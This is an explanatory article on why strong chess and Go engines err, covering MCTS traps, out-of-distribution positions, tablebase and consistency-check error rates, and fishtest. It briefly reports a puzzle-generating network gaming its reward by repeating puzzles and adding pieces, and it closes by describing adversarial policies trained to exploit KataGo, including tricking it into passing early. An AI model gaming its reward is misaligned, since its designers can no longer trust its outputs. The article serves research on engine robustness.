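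Ramanujan and colleagues found that traps were fairly common in positions from 200 grandmaster games. About 12 per cent of the positions 47 plies into a game contained a trap at level 5 or below. This figure overstates the danger to a competent player, because a position counts even if the only way into the trap is a move that nobody would consider. In Go, by contrast, the player with more territory wins, and one bad move rarely ends the game abruptly.

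A companion paper looked more closely at the cost of averaging. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, calculate how many winning visits a move needs before its average recovers from a bad start. If a move has an average value $v$ after $m$ visits and every later visit returns +1, its average reaches a target $t$ after

$$m \times \frac{t - v}{1 - t}$$

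more visits. With 1,000 visits at an average of −0.5, a move needs another 4,000 to reach +0.7, even though the search has already found the win.

They also built artificial games with two choices at every turn. One first move won by force, while the other lost by force but looked better on average. When the win was shallow and the refutation of the losing move was deep, UCT took about 560 rounds to settle on the winning move if its first few samples happened to favour it, and 3,800 if they favoured the losing move.

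Search time also grew with the depth of the winning plan. In another set of games, where the winning side had to find two key moves, placing the second key move two plies deeper multiplied the search time by about 2.4. The losing side could keep switching defences, and the search had to find an answer to each one. This helps explain why a mate as long as the one in Plaskett's puzzle is so difficult for MCTS.

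Searching more can even make an engine choose a worse move. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) presents a family of artificial games, modelled on properties of chess, in which this happens with the search algorithm UCT under a wide range of conditions. Because the games are artificial, they can help isolate a cause but can't show how often it affects a real engine.

Unlike UCT, Leela has a policy prior that can direct early visits to dangerous replies and a value network that can recognise many lost positions without playing them out, though the value network makes errors of its own. The network's quality matters a great deal. When Ramanujan and colleagues replaced the random games with the evaluation function of GNU Chess and gave UCT 50,000 rounds, UCT still played only about as well as a two-ply minimax search. Leela makes a similar number of evaluations per second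 and is close to Stockfish in strength.

Programmers can also reduce the harm from averaging by having the search mark a position as won, lost or drawn once it has proved the result, and pass that result up the tree. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) reports that this handled shallow traps in Breakthrough, a simpler board game, even when the program evaluated positions with random games. Leela has a similar feature called certainty propagation, which helps it find draws slightly earlier, according to Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020). The search still has to reach a proven result before it can pass it on, and in Plaskett's puzzle that result is 29 plies away.

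### Recent changes to Leela's search

Version 0.32 of Leela, released in 2025, lets users choose between several search algorithms. According to Leela Chess Zero's *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.0*, the original search remains the default under the name "classic". One of the new options plays the move with the highest policy prior. In Plaskett's puzzle, that would have been 1.Nxe3 with the network that Maharaj and colleagues used.

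Another option, "dag-preview", stores a position only once when several move orders lead to it. The search can then reuse results from one move order when it reaches the same position by another, but a first move that gets few visits can still go largely unexplored. According to *Lc0 Status Update*, a copy of the team's April 2026 update that Jung (2026) posted on a German chess forum, the team had made many improvements to this search and expected to drop the "preview" label. It had not yet decided whether to make the new search the default.

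## Positions unlike the games an engine learned from

Extra visits don't help much if the network misjudges the positions the search reaches. Researchers call a position *out of distribution* when it is unlike the games the network trained on. In such a position, the network can give wrong values throughout the tree, and its policy prior can steer the search away from the right move.

### What self-play leaves out

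AlphaZero's training games normally begin from the standard starting position. For the first 30 moves, the program picks moves partly at random, favouring those its search visited more often. After that, it always plays the most visited move. The network therefore learns mainly from positions that arise when a strong player plays against itself.

The Penrose position is very unlikely to appear in the games an engine learned from. Black has three dark-squared bishops, so it must have promoted at least two pawns to bishops instead of queens. It would also have had to trap a queen and two rooks behind its own pawns. A program that plays to win has no reason to do any of this.

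Self-play also becomes narrower as the program improves. Zahavy and colleagues point out that once a program is confident about the best moves, it rarely visits the positions that follow bad ones. If two moves are equally good, it may always play the same one and learn little about the other. This does little harm in games from the starting position, but it can matter when people use engines to analyse games full of mistakes.

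### Letting AlphaZero practise on the puzzles

To test this explanation, Zahavy and colleagues changed the positions from which training games began. They used the reduced version of AlphaZero, which trains in less than a day instead of a week, and let it search each test position with a million simulations, or rounds of MCTS. There were two test sets:

- The Challenge set has 15 puzzles, most of them with solutions several moves long. The program must find the right move at every step.
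- The Penrose set has 53 positions, including two by Penrose, variations on both, and other fortresses and blocked positions. It tests the score and ignores the move. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the program's value after the search must be within 0.25 of the true result.

In the main experiment, half the training games began from the usual starting position and half from a random position in the two sets. The researchers didn't give the program any solutions, so it had to learn from the results of its own games. They then added three further changes, one at a time:

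| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half the games start from the puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Also start from later steps of the Challenge puzzles | 88.23% | 96.23% |
| Also choose early moves more randomly | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Also vary the fifty-move count | 94.11% | 100% |

Some of these percentages don't fit the stated sizes of the sets. The Challenge figures match 2, 13, 15 and 16 puzzles out of 17, but no whole number out of 15. The figure of 3.64 per cent is 2 out of 55, but 2 out of 53 would be 3.77 per cent. The discrepancies are far too small to explain the improvement.

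The jump in the second row shows that the network could represent the right answers, since the researchers kept the same learning method and changed only where the games began. In one Challenge puzzle, Black is about to promote a pawn and White can draw only by moving the king to c1. The original network rated every legal move as a win for White. After training from the new starting positions, it gave the king move a high prior and scored the position correctly.

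The next three rows concern exploration. If the program plays the wrong first move in a long solution, it never reaches the later moves and can't learn from them. Starting some games partway through the solution avoids this, and choosing moves more randomly makes the program more likely to find the right move.

The last change made draws easier for the network to discover. The researchers started some games with the fifty-move count already at 20, 40, 60 or 80 plies out of 100. When the count starts at 80, a player who can't make progress gets a draw within 20 plies, so the network soon learns that the position is drawn.

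The program was trained on the same positions that the researchers used to test it, so these results don't show that it learned anything general. The researchers therefore ran two more experiments with the Penrose set, each with 36 positions for training and 17 for testing. In the first, they split the set at random, so most test positions closely resembled some of the training positions. The program scored 15 out of 17, or 88.24 per cent.

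In the second, the test set consisted of Penrose's original position and its 16 variations, and the program trained on everything else. The main text describes this as training on one Penrose position and testing on the other, but according to the appendix, the training set also included many other blocked positions. Training on other fortresses barely helped the program with this one, and it scored 2 out of 17 (11.76 per cent).

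Ordinary self-play can do better than the 3.64 per cent in the first row. A fully trained AlphaZero scored about 41 per cent on the Penrose set with the same number of simulations, without practising on any of the puzzles. Longer training on ordinary games evidently teaches a network something about blocked positions too.

### Removing positions from the training data

Nobody can say exactly which positions came up in millions of self-play games, but in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) chose their network's training data. The network has 270 million parameters and plays without search. It learned by imitating Stockfish 16's choices in about 528 million positions from games on Lichess, an online chess site.

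Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only through promotion. In these, a player had more pieces of one type than usual, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions, and on others even further from ordinary chess:

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
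| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| More pieces of one type than usual | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 3 to 15 knights and 2 to 4 rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's ability to make legal moves carried over much better than its ability to choose good ones. In the last row, nine out of ten moves were legal but almost none matched Stockfish's. In the puzzles of the removed types, its only illegal moves were moves of a piece that was shielding its own king, which it made in 4 of the 342 positions that had such a piece.

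Matching Stockfish's first choice is a strict test when several moves are good. Many first moves are reasonable in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, and 89 per cent of the network's moves there were among Stockfish's top ten. The puzzles give a fairer comparison because each usually has only one good move, and the network's score on them fell by less than three points. The network could therefore handle unfamiliar sets of pieces when the position had a clear tactical solution.

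Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play full games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of the six players in standard chess but fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, where some of its opponents were human, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest that the results differ because people also lose their memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches for moves the same way in both games.

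The network did worst in Horde, where it finished last. In this variant, White has 36 pawns and no king and tries to checkmate Black as usual, while Black has the ordinary pieces and wins by capturing everything White has. The network won 76 of 250 games as Black but only 31 of 250 as White.

A rating of 1550 is about average on Lichess, so these results can't show how a top engine would perform. Leela is far stronger, and its search can correct some of its network's mistakes.

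### A team of different players

If one program's games cover too narrow a range of positions, several programs with different styles might cover a wider one. Zahavy and colleagues tried this with a team of ten players that share one network. An extra input identifies the player, so the network can produce ten different priors and values for the same position.

Player 0 trains only to win. Each of the others also earns a reward for putting its pieces on different squares from its most similar teammate:

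$$r = \left(1 - \left(\frac{D}{\ell}\right)^3\right)\,\phi\cdot(\psi_i - \psi_j)$$

Here $\phi$ records where the pieces stand after a move, and $\psi_i$ is the average of these records over player $i$'s games. Player $j$ is the teammate whose average is closest to player $i$'s, $D$ is the distance between their averages, and $\ell$ is the target distance. When $D$ is half of $\ell$, the first factor is 0.875, so player $i$ earns a reward for reaching positions more typical of its own games than of player $j$'s. When $D$ equals $\ell$, this reward is zero and player $i$ is rewarded only for winning. When $D$ exceeds $\ell$, the factor is negative, which moves the averages closer together and stops the players from playing badly just to be different.

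The players did develop different habits. One castled earlier than most and another later, while a third often placed a bishop on g2.

Each player searches the puzzle position separately, and a rule picks one player's answer using the values from the searches. The table gives the team's gains in percentage points over a single, fully trained AlphaZero, with 100 million simulations per search. The last column counts a puzzle as solved if any of the ten players solved it. This is an upper limit for any selection rule, because picking the right player every time would require knowing the solution.

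| Test set | Player 0 alone | Player picked by the rule | Any player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge (15 puzzles) | +12.2 | +12.2 | +23.3 |
| Penrose (53) | +5.0 | +4.4 | +9.4 |
| Hard positions from TalkChess (about 200) | +2.4 | +11.5 | +18.2 |
| Hard Lichess puzzles (560) | +2.5 | +4.1 | +5.0 |
| Strategic Test Suite (1,088) | −0.2 | +0.2 | +2.5 |

The TalkChess positions give the best evidence that the team helps, because most of the gain there came from choosing among different players. On the Challenge set, the rule added nothing to player 0's result, and 12 points is less than two puzzles. The researchers also trained only one full-size version of each program, so part of player 0's lead over AlphaZero could be luck.

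The team needs ten searches instead of one, and the extra searches could help even if all the players were the same. To check this, the researchers had player 0 of a smaller team search the Lichess puzzles several times with different random choices. Different players solved more puzzles than one player making repeated attempts. Combining several separately trained AlphaZeros also helped, but each one requires its own full training run.

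The team also did better than AlphaZero in games from 74 opening positions, most of which strongly favoured one side, with 400 simulations per move. Player 0 was about 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, and choosing a player for each opening raised the lead to 50. The choice relied on results from other games with the same openings, so the team would not gain the extra 20 points in an opening it had never played.

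Some of the players solved positions from the Penrose set without practising on them, which AlphaZero couldn't do. But about 45 per cent of the set's positions were not solved by any of the ten players. Different playing styles broaden the range of training games, but every player still plays to win and has little reason to build a fortress out of its own trapped pieces.

Steingrimsson had found a similar problem in 2021, when he studied how Leela handles fortresses. According to Zahavy and colleagues, he added or removed pieces in known fortresses and found that Leela often missed the solution because it hadn't explored the right move enough. Results improved when he considered several of its top moves and guided it through the stages of a position. He concluded that Leela had trouble generalising to such positions, and suggested training a group of players with different skills.

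### When practice isn't enough

More varied games help only if the network can learn the right rule from them. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, tested this with Nim, which has a simple, exact solution. Players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find out who is winning, write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, this gives:

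| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The player to move is losing if every total is even, and winning otherwise. Here the first and last totals are odd. Taking the whole heap of 9 makes both even, so it is a winning move.

*Parity*, meaning whether a total is odd or even, is hard for neural networks to learn. A network usually improves by learning partial patterns, such as that the side with an extra rook tends to win. Nim may have no partial patterns. If one heap is hidden, the others may give no clue about who is winning, whereas seeing most of a chessboard usually gives a fair idea.

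Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on three versions of Nim and compared its network with the exact solution:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network picks the right winner | Policy's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | much better than random |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | smaller advantage |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | almost random |

With seven heaps, the value network did no better than chance. Yet the program's rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off, so it had become better at beating itself without learning to judge positions. Zhou and Riis call a player a "champion" if it gets the best possible result from the starting position, and an "expert" if it finds the best move in every position that can arise.

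From the starting position above, the five-heap program's policy gave a prior of 97.9 per cent to the winning move, taking the whole heap of 9. If the first player instead takes 2 counters from the heap of 7, leaving 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning reply is to take 7 from the heap of 9. But the policy gave 97.4 per cent to taking 8 from that heap, which loses.

Search didn't correct this mistake. Based on the share of visits Zhou and Riis report, the search visited the winning move once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million. This position is only one move from the start, but the trained program almost always opens by taking all 9, so it would rarely have reached the position late in training. That may be why it played so badly there.

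Two further experiments with five heaps tested whether the network was the problem. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced it with tables that store a separate prior and value for each position. The policy table reached about 80 per cent accuracy, roughly twice the policy network's. The value table did about as well as the value network on this small board.

In the second experiment, Zhou and Riis changed the rules of Nim so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy in this version is to take one counter at a time and run out of moves last. The network learned this within ten rounds of training, which they see as evidence that parity causes the difficulty in ordinary Nim. But the new game is also much simpler in every other way, so the network's quick success doesn't establish that parity is the cause.

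The network was also small, and it processed the heaps in sequence, although their order doesn't matter in Nim. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that other designs might do better and that they haven't proved the task impossible. Their results show that self-play can stall even in a game with a short exact solution, but they don't show that every AlphaZero-style program would fail.

Parity also matters in some chess endings. If both sides would lose by moving their kings, the player who runs out of spare pawn moves first is in zugzwang, so the result can depend on whether the number of spare moves is odd or even. Zhou and Riis gave Leela a position of this kind. Leela's policy prior was 50.4 per cent for a losing pawn move and 20.7 per cent for the winning one. But the value network rated both moves correctly, and the search switched to the winning move after examining three positions.

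Leela can also fail in positions from real games. In a game between Stockfish 12 and Leela, White had a forced checkmate in five moves. The winning first move had the second-highest prior, at 16.5 per cent, and the value network gave it almost the same score as the move with the highest prior. Leela searched more than a million positions without finding the mate.

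## How often strong engines err, and why known errors remain

Individual positions prove that strong engines err, but not how often. Researchers have measured the error rate in several ways, with results ranging from about half of the positions tested to one in 29,000. The results differ mostly because the researchers chose the positions differently.

### Hard puzzles at full strength

The verdicts on the Penrose variations came from a weakened web version of Stockfish. Zahavy and colleagues also tested Stockfish 8, Stockfish 15 and Crystal at full strength, on 16 processor threads with a gigabyte of memory for storing positions. Each engine had 2 minutes per move in a short test and 20 in a long one. The fully trained AlphaZero had 1 million simulations in the short test and 100 million in the long one, which the researchers treat as equivalent to the other engines' search times. Each cell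 gives the percentage solved in the short test, then in the long one.

| Test set | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 15 | Crystal | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge (15 puzzles) | 34.7 → 46.7 | 46.7 → 51.3 | 51.8 → 53.3 | 28.9 → 30.0 |
| Penrose (53) | 30.4 → 32.2 | 42.3 → 56.6 | 54.5 → 58.5 | 40.9 → 45.3 |
| Hard positions from TalkChess (about 200) | 56.7 → 73.9 | 79.6 → 87.6 | 81.5 → 87.6 | 32.4 → 66.0 |
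| Hard Lichess puzzles (560) | 97.6 → 99.7 | 99.0 → 99.9 | 98.4 → 99.9 | 85.5 → 93.7 |
| Strategic Test Suite (1,088) | 97.0 → 97.4 | 98.3 → 99.5 | 98.4 → 99.2 | 96.0 → 97.0 |

Stockfish improved a lot between versions 8 and 15, most of all on the Penrose set, which tests the engine's score for a position instead of its move. Version 8 still scored positions with a handwritten evaluation function. With ten times as much time, Stockfish 15 got 30 of the 53 Penrose positions right instead of about 22. The extra time probably helped because some of the positions have so few free pieces that a longer search runs out of moves that don't repeat, although the set is full of fortresses, where extra depth generally shouldn't help.

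The two hardest sets consist of positions that already had a reputation for fooling engines. Zahavy and colleagues took some from Copeland's article and from Steingrimsson's study of fortresses, and composed others themselves. Penrose's original position and its variations make up 17 of the 53 in the Penrose set, so an engine can fail all 17 because of one misunderstanding. With a different choice of variations, the same engine could have scored well above or below 57 per cent.

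The Lichess set has the opposite bias. The researchers started from 3 million Lichess puzzles, drawn from 300 million analysed games, and took the 20,000 with the highest difficulty ratings. From these they selected puzzles that Stockfish 15 failed to solve when limited to searching 10,000 positions, which takes a small fraction of a second. But Stockfish had also checked the solutions, so a puzzle that it could never solve would be unlikely to get into the collection. A score of 99.9 per cent therefore shows mainly that Stockfish, given time, reproduces its own earlier analysis.

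None of these percentages measures how often engines err in ordinary games. To estimate that, researchers would have to sample positions from games regardless of whether engines found them difficult.

Puzzle results don't rank engines by playing strength either. Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Testing* warns developers that an engine's success on test positions doesn't necessarily match its results against opponents. For example, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 convincingly in DeepMind's published matches, and Zahavy and colleagues' retrained version did equally well against Stockfish 8. Yet in the 20-minute test, Stockfish 8 solved more puzzles than AlphaZero in every set except Penrose.

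### Endings with a known answer

Tablebases allow a much cleaner measurement of errors, because they give the true result of every position with up to seven pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) compared Leela's moves with perfect play in nine endings with three or four pieces, counting kings. They tested every distinct legal position in which some moves kept the best possible result and others didn't. Only moves that changed the true result counted as mistakes, so Leela didn't have to find the quickest win.

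They used two networks from the same training run. The weak one had received only 60 updates since its random start, while the strong one was the best available in May 2021. Each network played once by policy prior alone and once with a search of 400 simulations. Adding up their results for the six four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions in all, gives these error rates:

| | Weak network | Strong network |
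|---|---|---|
| Policy prior alone | 10% | 0.23% |
| With 400 simulations | 0.83% | 0.0035% |

With the strong network and a search, Leela made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. It made none in the three-piece endings. More than half came in endings with one pawn on each side, where it erred in about one in 11,000 positions.

Longer searches generally reduced the errors further. In won positions where each side had a pawn, the strong network's error rate was 0.44 per cent with no search, 0.010 per cent with 400 simulations and 0.0015 per cent with 1,600. In Haque and colleagues' results for a pawn against a rook, however, the error rate rose between 800 and 1,600 simulations in both won and drawn positions, although they write that deeper search helped consistently.

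The remaining mistakes came in positions where the win, or the loss to be avoided, was far off. In positions closer to the end, the search corrected every error in the policy. Without search, the policy did worst at distances that few positions in the tablebase share. Such positions may also have been rare in training, but Haque and colleagues didn't have counts from the training games to check.

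Some of the errors were traced through Leela's search. In one position, two king moves win and a third, to c3, only draws. The network gave the drawing move both the highest prior, at 32 per cent, and the highest value, and the search kept choosing it until about 12,000 simulations. In another position, a pawn move to d4 wins and had a slightly higher prior than a king move that draws. The policy alone would have played the pawn move, but the value network rated the king move higher, so the search chose it. Leela switched permanently to the pawn move only after about 2,700 simulations. A short search can therefore make an engine play worse than its policy alone when its values are less accurate than its priors.

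Leela reached 40,000 positions a second in 2021, and at that speed even 12,000 simulations take less than a third of a second. The error rate at tournament speed would be much lower than one in 29,000, and an engine with access to a tablebase wouldn't have to rely on its network. These endings are also far simpler than most positions in a game. But the study tested every position instead of a selection, so its rates are exact for the engine and search budget it used.

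A later comparison with Stockfish is harder to interpret. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested both engines on 17 endings with three to five pieces, using a 1 per cent sample of the five-piece positions. Without search, Stockfish 15.1 made mistakes in 1.47 per cent of won positions and 1.67 per cent of drawn ones. Leela's rates were 1.32 and 1.07 per cent. When both engines could search 400 positions per move in four of the endings, they made far fewer errors, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish.

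To make the comparison fair, Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to an Elo rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's strength setting offered. That setting deliberately weakens Stockfish, which could explain the odd finding that, with a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87 per cent of its mistakes came in positions where White was attacking the pawn. A limit of 400 positions also favours Leela, because Stockfish normally makes up for its smaller network by examining far more positions. The study provides little evidence of how either engine plays these endings at full strength.

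### Positions that must have the same value

With more than seven pieces on the board, nobody has the true results to compare an engine's scores with. Researchers can still catch some errors by giving the engine two positions that must have the same value. If the scores differ widely, at least one is wrong, even if no human can tell which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela this way with 400 simulations per position. They used four checks:

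- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, the value should be the same before and after it.
- **Best move.** The value should hardly change after the engine's own recommended move.
- **Colour swap.** If White and Black exchange set-ups and the other player is to move, the player to move should have the same chances as before.
- **Rotation or reflection.** Without pawns or castling, turning or flipping the board changes nothing.

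For the first three, they took 400,000 positions from a database of games. The last needed positions without pawns, which are rare in games, so they generated 200,000 at random. Leela's values run from −1 to +1, so a difference of 0.5 equals the gap between an even position and one where a player expects to score 75 per cent.

| Check | Differs by more than 0.1 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
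| Rotation or reflection | 6.1% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Best move | 2.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 0.07% | under 0.01% | 0% |

The second row comes closest to an error rate for ordinary chess. In about one game position in 3,300, Leela's value changed by more than 0.5 after the move it had just recommended. This doesn't always mean the move was bad, because the earlier value may have been wrong. In one position from a master game, though, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero, because White could now play for checkmate.

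Running eight times as many simulations reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those with the largest inconsistencies. With 1,600 simulations per position, serious failures (differences above 0.5) appeared in 0.05 per cent of random positions and in 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of those the algorithm produced. An average over random positions can therefore greatly understate how often an engine fails when somebody is looking for its weaknesses.

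Fluri and colleagues also found failures of all four kinds in Stockfish, though its scores aren't directly comparable with Leela's. The checks can miss errors that an engine makes consistently. An engine that scores the Penrose position as lost will probably also score it as lost with the colours swapped, so it passes the test despite being wrong both times.

Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) compared Stockfish 15's scores for more than 40,000 positions with its scores for transformed versions of them, a method software engineers call *metamorphic testing*. They reported considerable deviations for every relation they tested between the two sets of scores. *Beyond Accuracy* has since applied similar checks to language models that evaluate chess positions.

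In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated the experiment by Méndez and colleagues and got almost the same figures. In about 10 per cent of the positions, swapping the colours changed the score by more than a pawn and by a large proportion of its size. But Méndez and colleagues had limited Stockfish to a depth of 10 plies, and many of their positions were random arrangements of pieces. Martin and colleagues interviewed four titled players, who all said a depth of 10 was too low for any use.

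Searching more deeply didn't help on the original positions, where failures of the colour-swap check were more common at depth 20. They became much rarer when Martin and colleagues combined that depth with positions from real games. Across 21,000 Lichess positions, a left-right reflection almost never changed the score by more than 0.3 pawns. When the researchers ran Stockfish for 15 minutes on each of 200 realistic positions, the inconsistencies always stopped at some depth and didn't return.

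In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15 gave White +0.66 at depth 20. Swapping the colours should have changed the score to −0.66, but Stockfish gave −2.17. From depth 25 onward, the two scores agreed to within the researchers' tolerance. An analyst who stopped at depth 20 would have had no warning that the score was unreliable.

### The order of moves

Martin and colleagues traced many of these differences to the order in which Stockfish generates legal moves. That order depends on where the pieces stand, so reflecting the board changes the order in which the engine first tries the moves. The researchers altered the code so that matching moves came in the same order in both positions. At depth 10, this removed 95 per cent of the differences in random positions and 64 per cent in positions from Lichess.

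At depth 20 it completely removed only 10 and 5 per cent of them. The figure rises to around half if a remaining difference of less than 0.4 counts as agreement. Move order is therefore a full explanation for shallow searches but only a partial one for deeper ones.

The largest differences arose when Stockfish found a forced mate in one position but not in its reflection. This happened in more than 3 per cent of the random positions and 0.4 per cent of those from Lichess. In a sample of the cases that move order didn't explain, most seemed to be positions where one side was already winning easily, so a missed mate was unlikely to change the result.

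Martin and colleagues attribute the effect to noisy early estimates, which alpha-beta search then amplifies. But pure alpha-beta search returns the same value whatever order it searches the moves in. The order probably matters because Stockfish also searches later moves less deeply (late move reductions) and prunes moves based on guesses. It can therefore search a position and its reflection differently, even though they are the same problem.

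Martin and colleagues call this "a feature, not a bug". A patch could keep the order the same under reflection, but it would take extra computation and, they believe, wouldn't make the engine stronger.

### Puzzles made to delay an engine

Researchers can also generate difficult positions instead of collecting them. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained a neural network on Lichess puzzles and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful outputs, to make it produce more surprising ones. A position earned a reward of 1 if it met two conditions:

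1. The best move had to improve the player's winning chances by at least 0.5, on Stockfish's estimate, compared with the second-best move.
2. The solution had to be counter-intuitive. This score combined several measurements from Stockfish and AlphaZero searches, with the most weight on the depth at which Stockfish first found the solution.

Other legal positions scored 0, and illegal ones scored −2. The reward was easy to exploit at first. The network tended to produce one high-scoring puzzle repeatedly, and it learned to raise the reward by adding pieces, such as a second white queen. Feng and colleagues blocked both by rejecting positions that were too similar to earlier ones or had more pieces of a type than a player starts with.

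After this training, 2.5 per cent of the network's positions were counter-intuitive by the researchers' measure, up from 0.22 per cent before. The figure for the Lichess puzzles it had learned from was 2.1 per cent. In one of the new puzzles, White gives check on g6, leaving both rooks undefended. After Black takes one rook, White plays a quiet queen move to a1 and gives up the other. White's remaining queen and bishop are enough to win. Feng and colleagues write that Stockfish "needs a moment" to find the first move and then confirms that nothing else wins.

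This method can produce almost unlimited positions that slow Stockfish down, but it can't find errors that more time doesn't fix. Stockfish decides whether a puzzle has a valid solution, so a position it misjudges at every depth would earn either no reward or a reward for the wrong answer. The 2.5 per cent figure describes the puzzle generator's output, not how often Stockfish is slow in a game.

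### Why Stockfish leaves known errors in place

Stockfish's developers know about many of these failures. They test proposed changes on *fishtest*, a network of volunteers' computers that plays the changed version against the current one. The games continue until the results are clear enough to accept or reject the change. A change meant to make the engine stronger normally has to pass at a short time limit and again at a longer one, even if it solves a famous puzzle.

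Code for rare positions usually fails to make an engine stronger, as an example with invented but plausible numbers shows. Suppose a new rule recognises a type of fortress that matters in one game in 1,000, and gains half a point each time. The average gain is 0.0005 points per game, or about 0.35 Elo. If the rule slows the engine by 1 per cent, and doubling the engine's speed adds 50 Elo, the slowdown loses about 0.7 Elo, twice what the rule gains. The rule would break even only if such fortresses mattered in about one game in 500.

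Even a rule that took no time to compute would be hard to get accepted. If two-thirds of the games are draws, it would take more than a million games to distinguish a gain of 0.0005 points per game from luck. The developers also accept changes that simplify the code as long as they don't seem to weaken the engine. Removing code that helps only in very rare positions makes no measurable difference, so they may later remove it.

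The altered Stockfish that was better at finding moves like Shirov's bishop sacrifice was weaker overall, scoring only 45 per cent against the official version. Rejecting such changes makes sense for an engine meant to win games, but it serves some users less well, such as analysts who study blocked positions or composers who want the shortest mate.

Another limitation of Fishtest is that both players are versions of Stockfish, so neither is likely to aim for a fortress that both misjudge. An error that a human could provoke on purpose may hardly ever change the result of these games.

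### What Crystal gains

Crystal's developers made the opposite choice and added code for fortresses to Stockfish. The added code helped most when time was short. With 2 minutes per move, Crystal got about 29 of the 53 Penrose positions right, compared with 22 for Stockfish 15. Stockfish got 30 right with 20 minutes per move, so on this set the code helped almost as much as ten times the thinking time. When Crystal also had 20 minutes, it was ahead by only one position.

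Crystal gained little outside fortresses. It solved about four more of the TalkChess positions than Stockfish at 2 minutes and the same number at 20. On the Lichess puzzles it solved about three fewer at 2 minutes. These differences are too small to show whether the extra code slows Crystal down in other positions, and puzzle sets can't measure how much the code weakens its play in full games.

Speed is one obstacle to a repair, and another is that nobody has a reliable rule for recognising every fortress. Crystal has code written to recognise them, but it misjudged 22 of the 53 positions even with 20 minutes for each. The small AlphaZero scored above 95 per cent on this set, but it had trained on the same positions.

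## Go programs beaten by opponents trained to exploit them

Researchers can test an engine against an *adversarial policy*, a player trained to beat that particular engine by exploiting its errors, instead of against near-copies of the engine. In Go, these players beat programs far stronger than any human, even though they lost to amateurs.

### The rules of Go

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, normally 19 by 19. The stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.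 A weaker player may begin with extra stones, called a handicap.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play and chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained players to beat it. These players could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights, and the network stayed fixed while they learned. Anyone who can run a copy of KataGo has this much access.

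The attacker learned much like AlphaZero, but it played its training games against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary search looks for moves that work against strong replies, but this one could also find bad moves that work because KataGo answers them wrongly.

The attacker's network started out random and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early version of KataGo. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they moved on to a later version or let KataGo search more.

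The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. Human players would treat those stones as lost, but the computer rules that KataGo used gave it no points for an area that still had enemy stones in it. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

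The trick depends on a technicality in the scoring, and the researchers easily blocked it. They stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. But a new attacker trained against the protected version found a much more serious weakness. Training this attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
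|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | no search | 1,048 | 100% |
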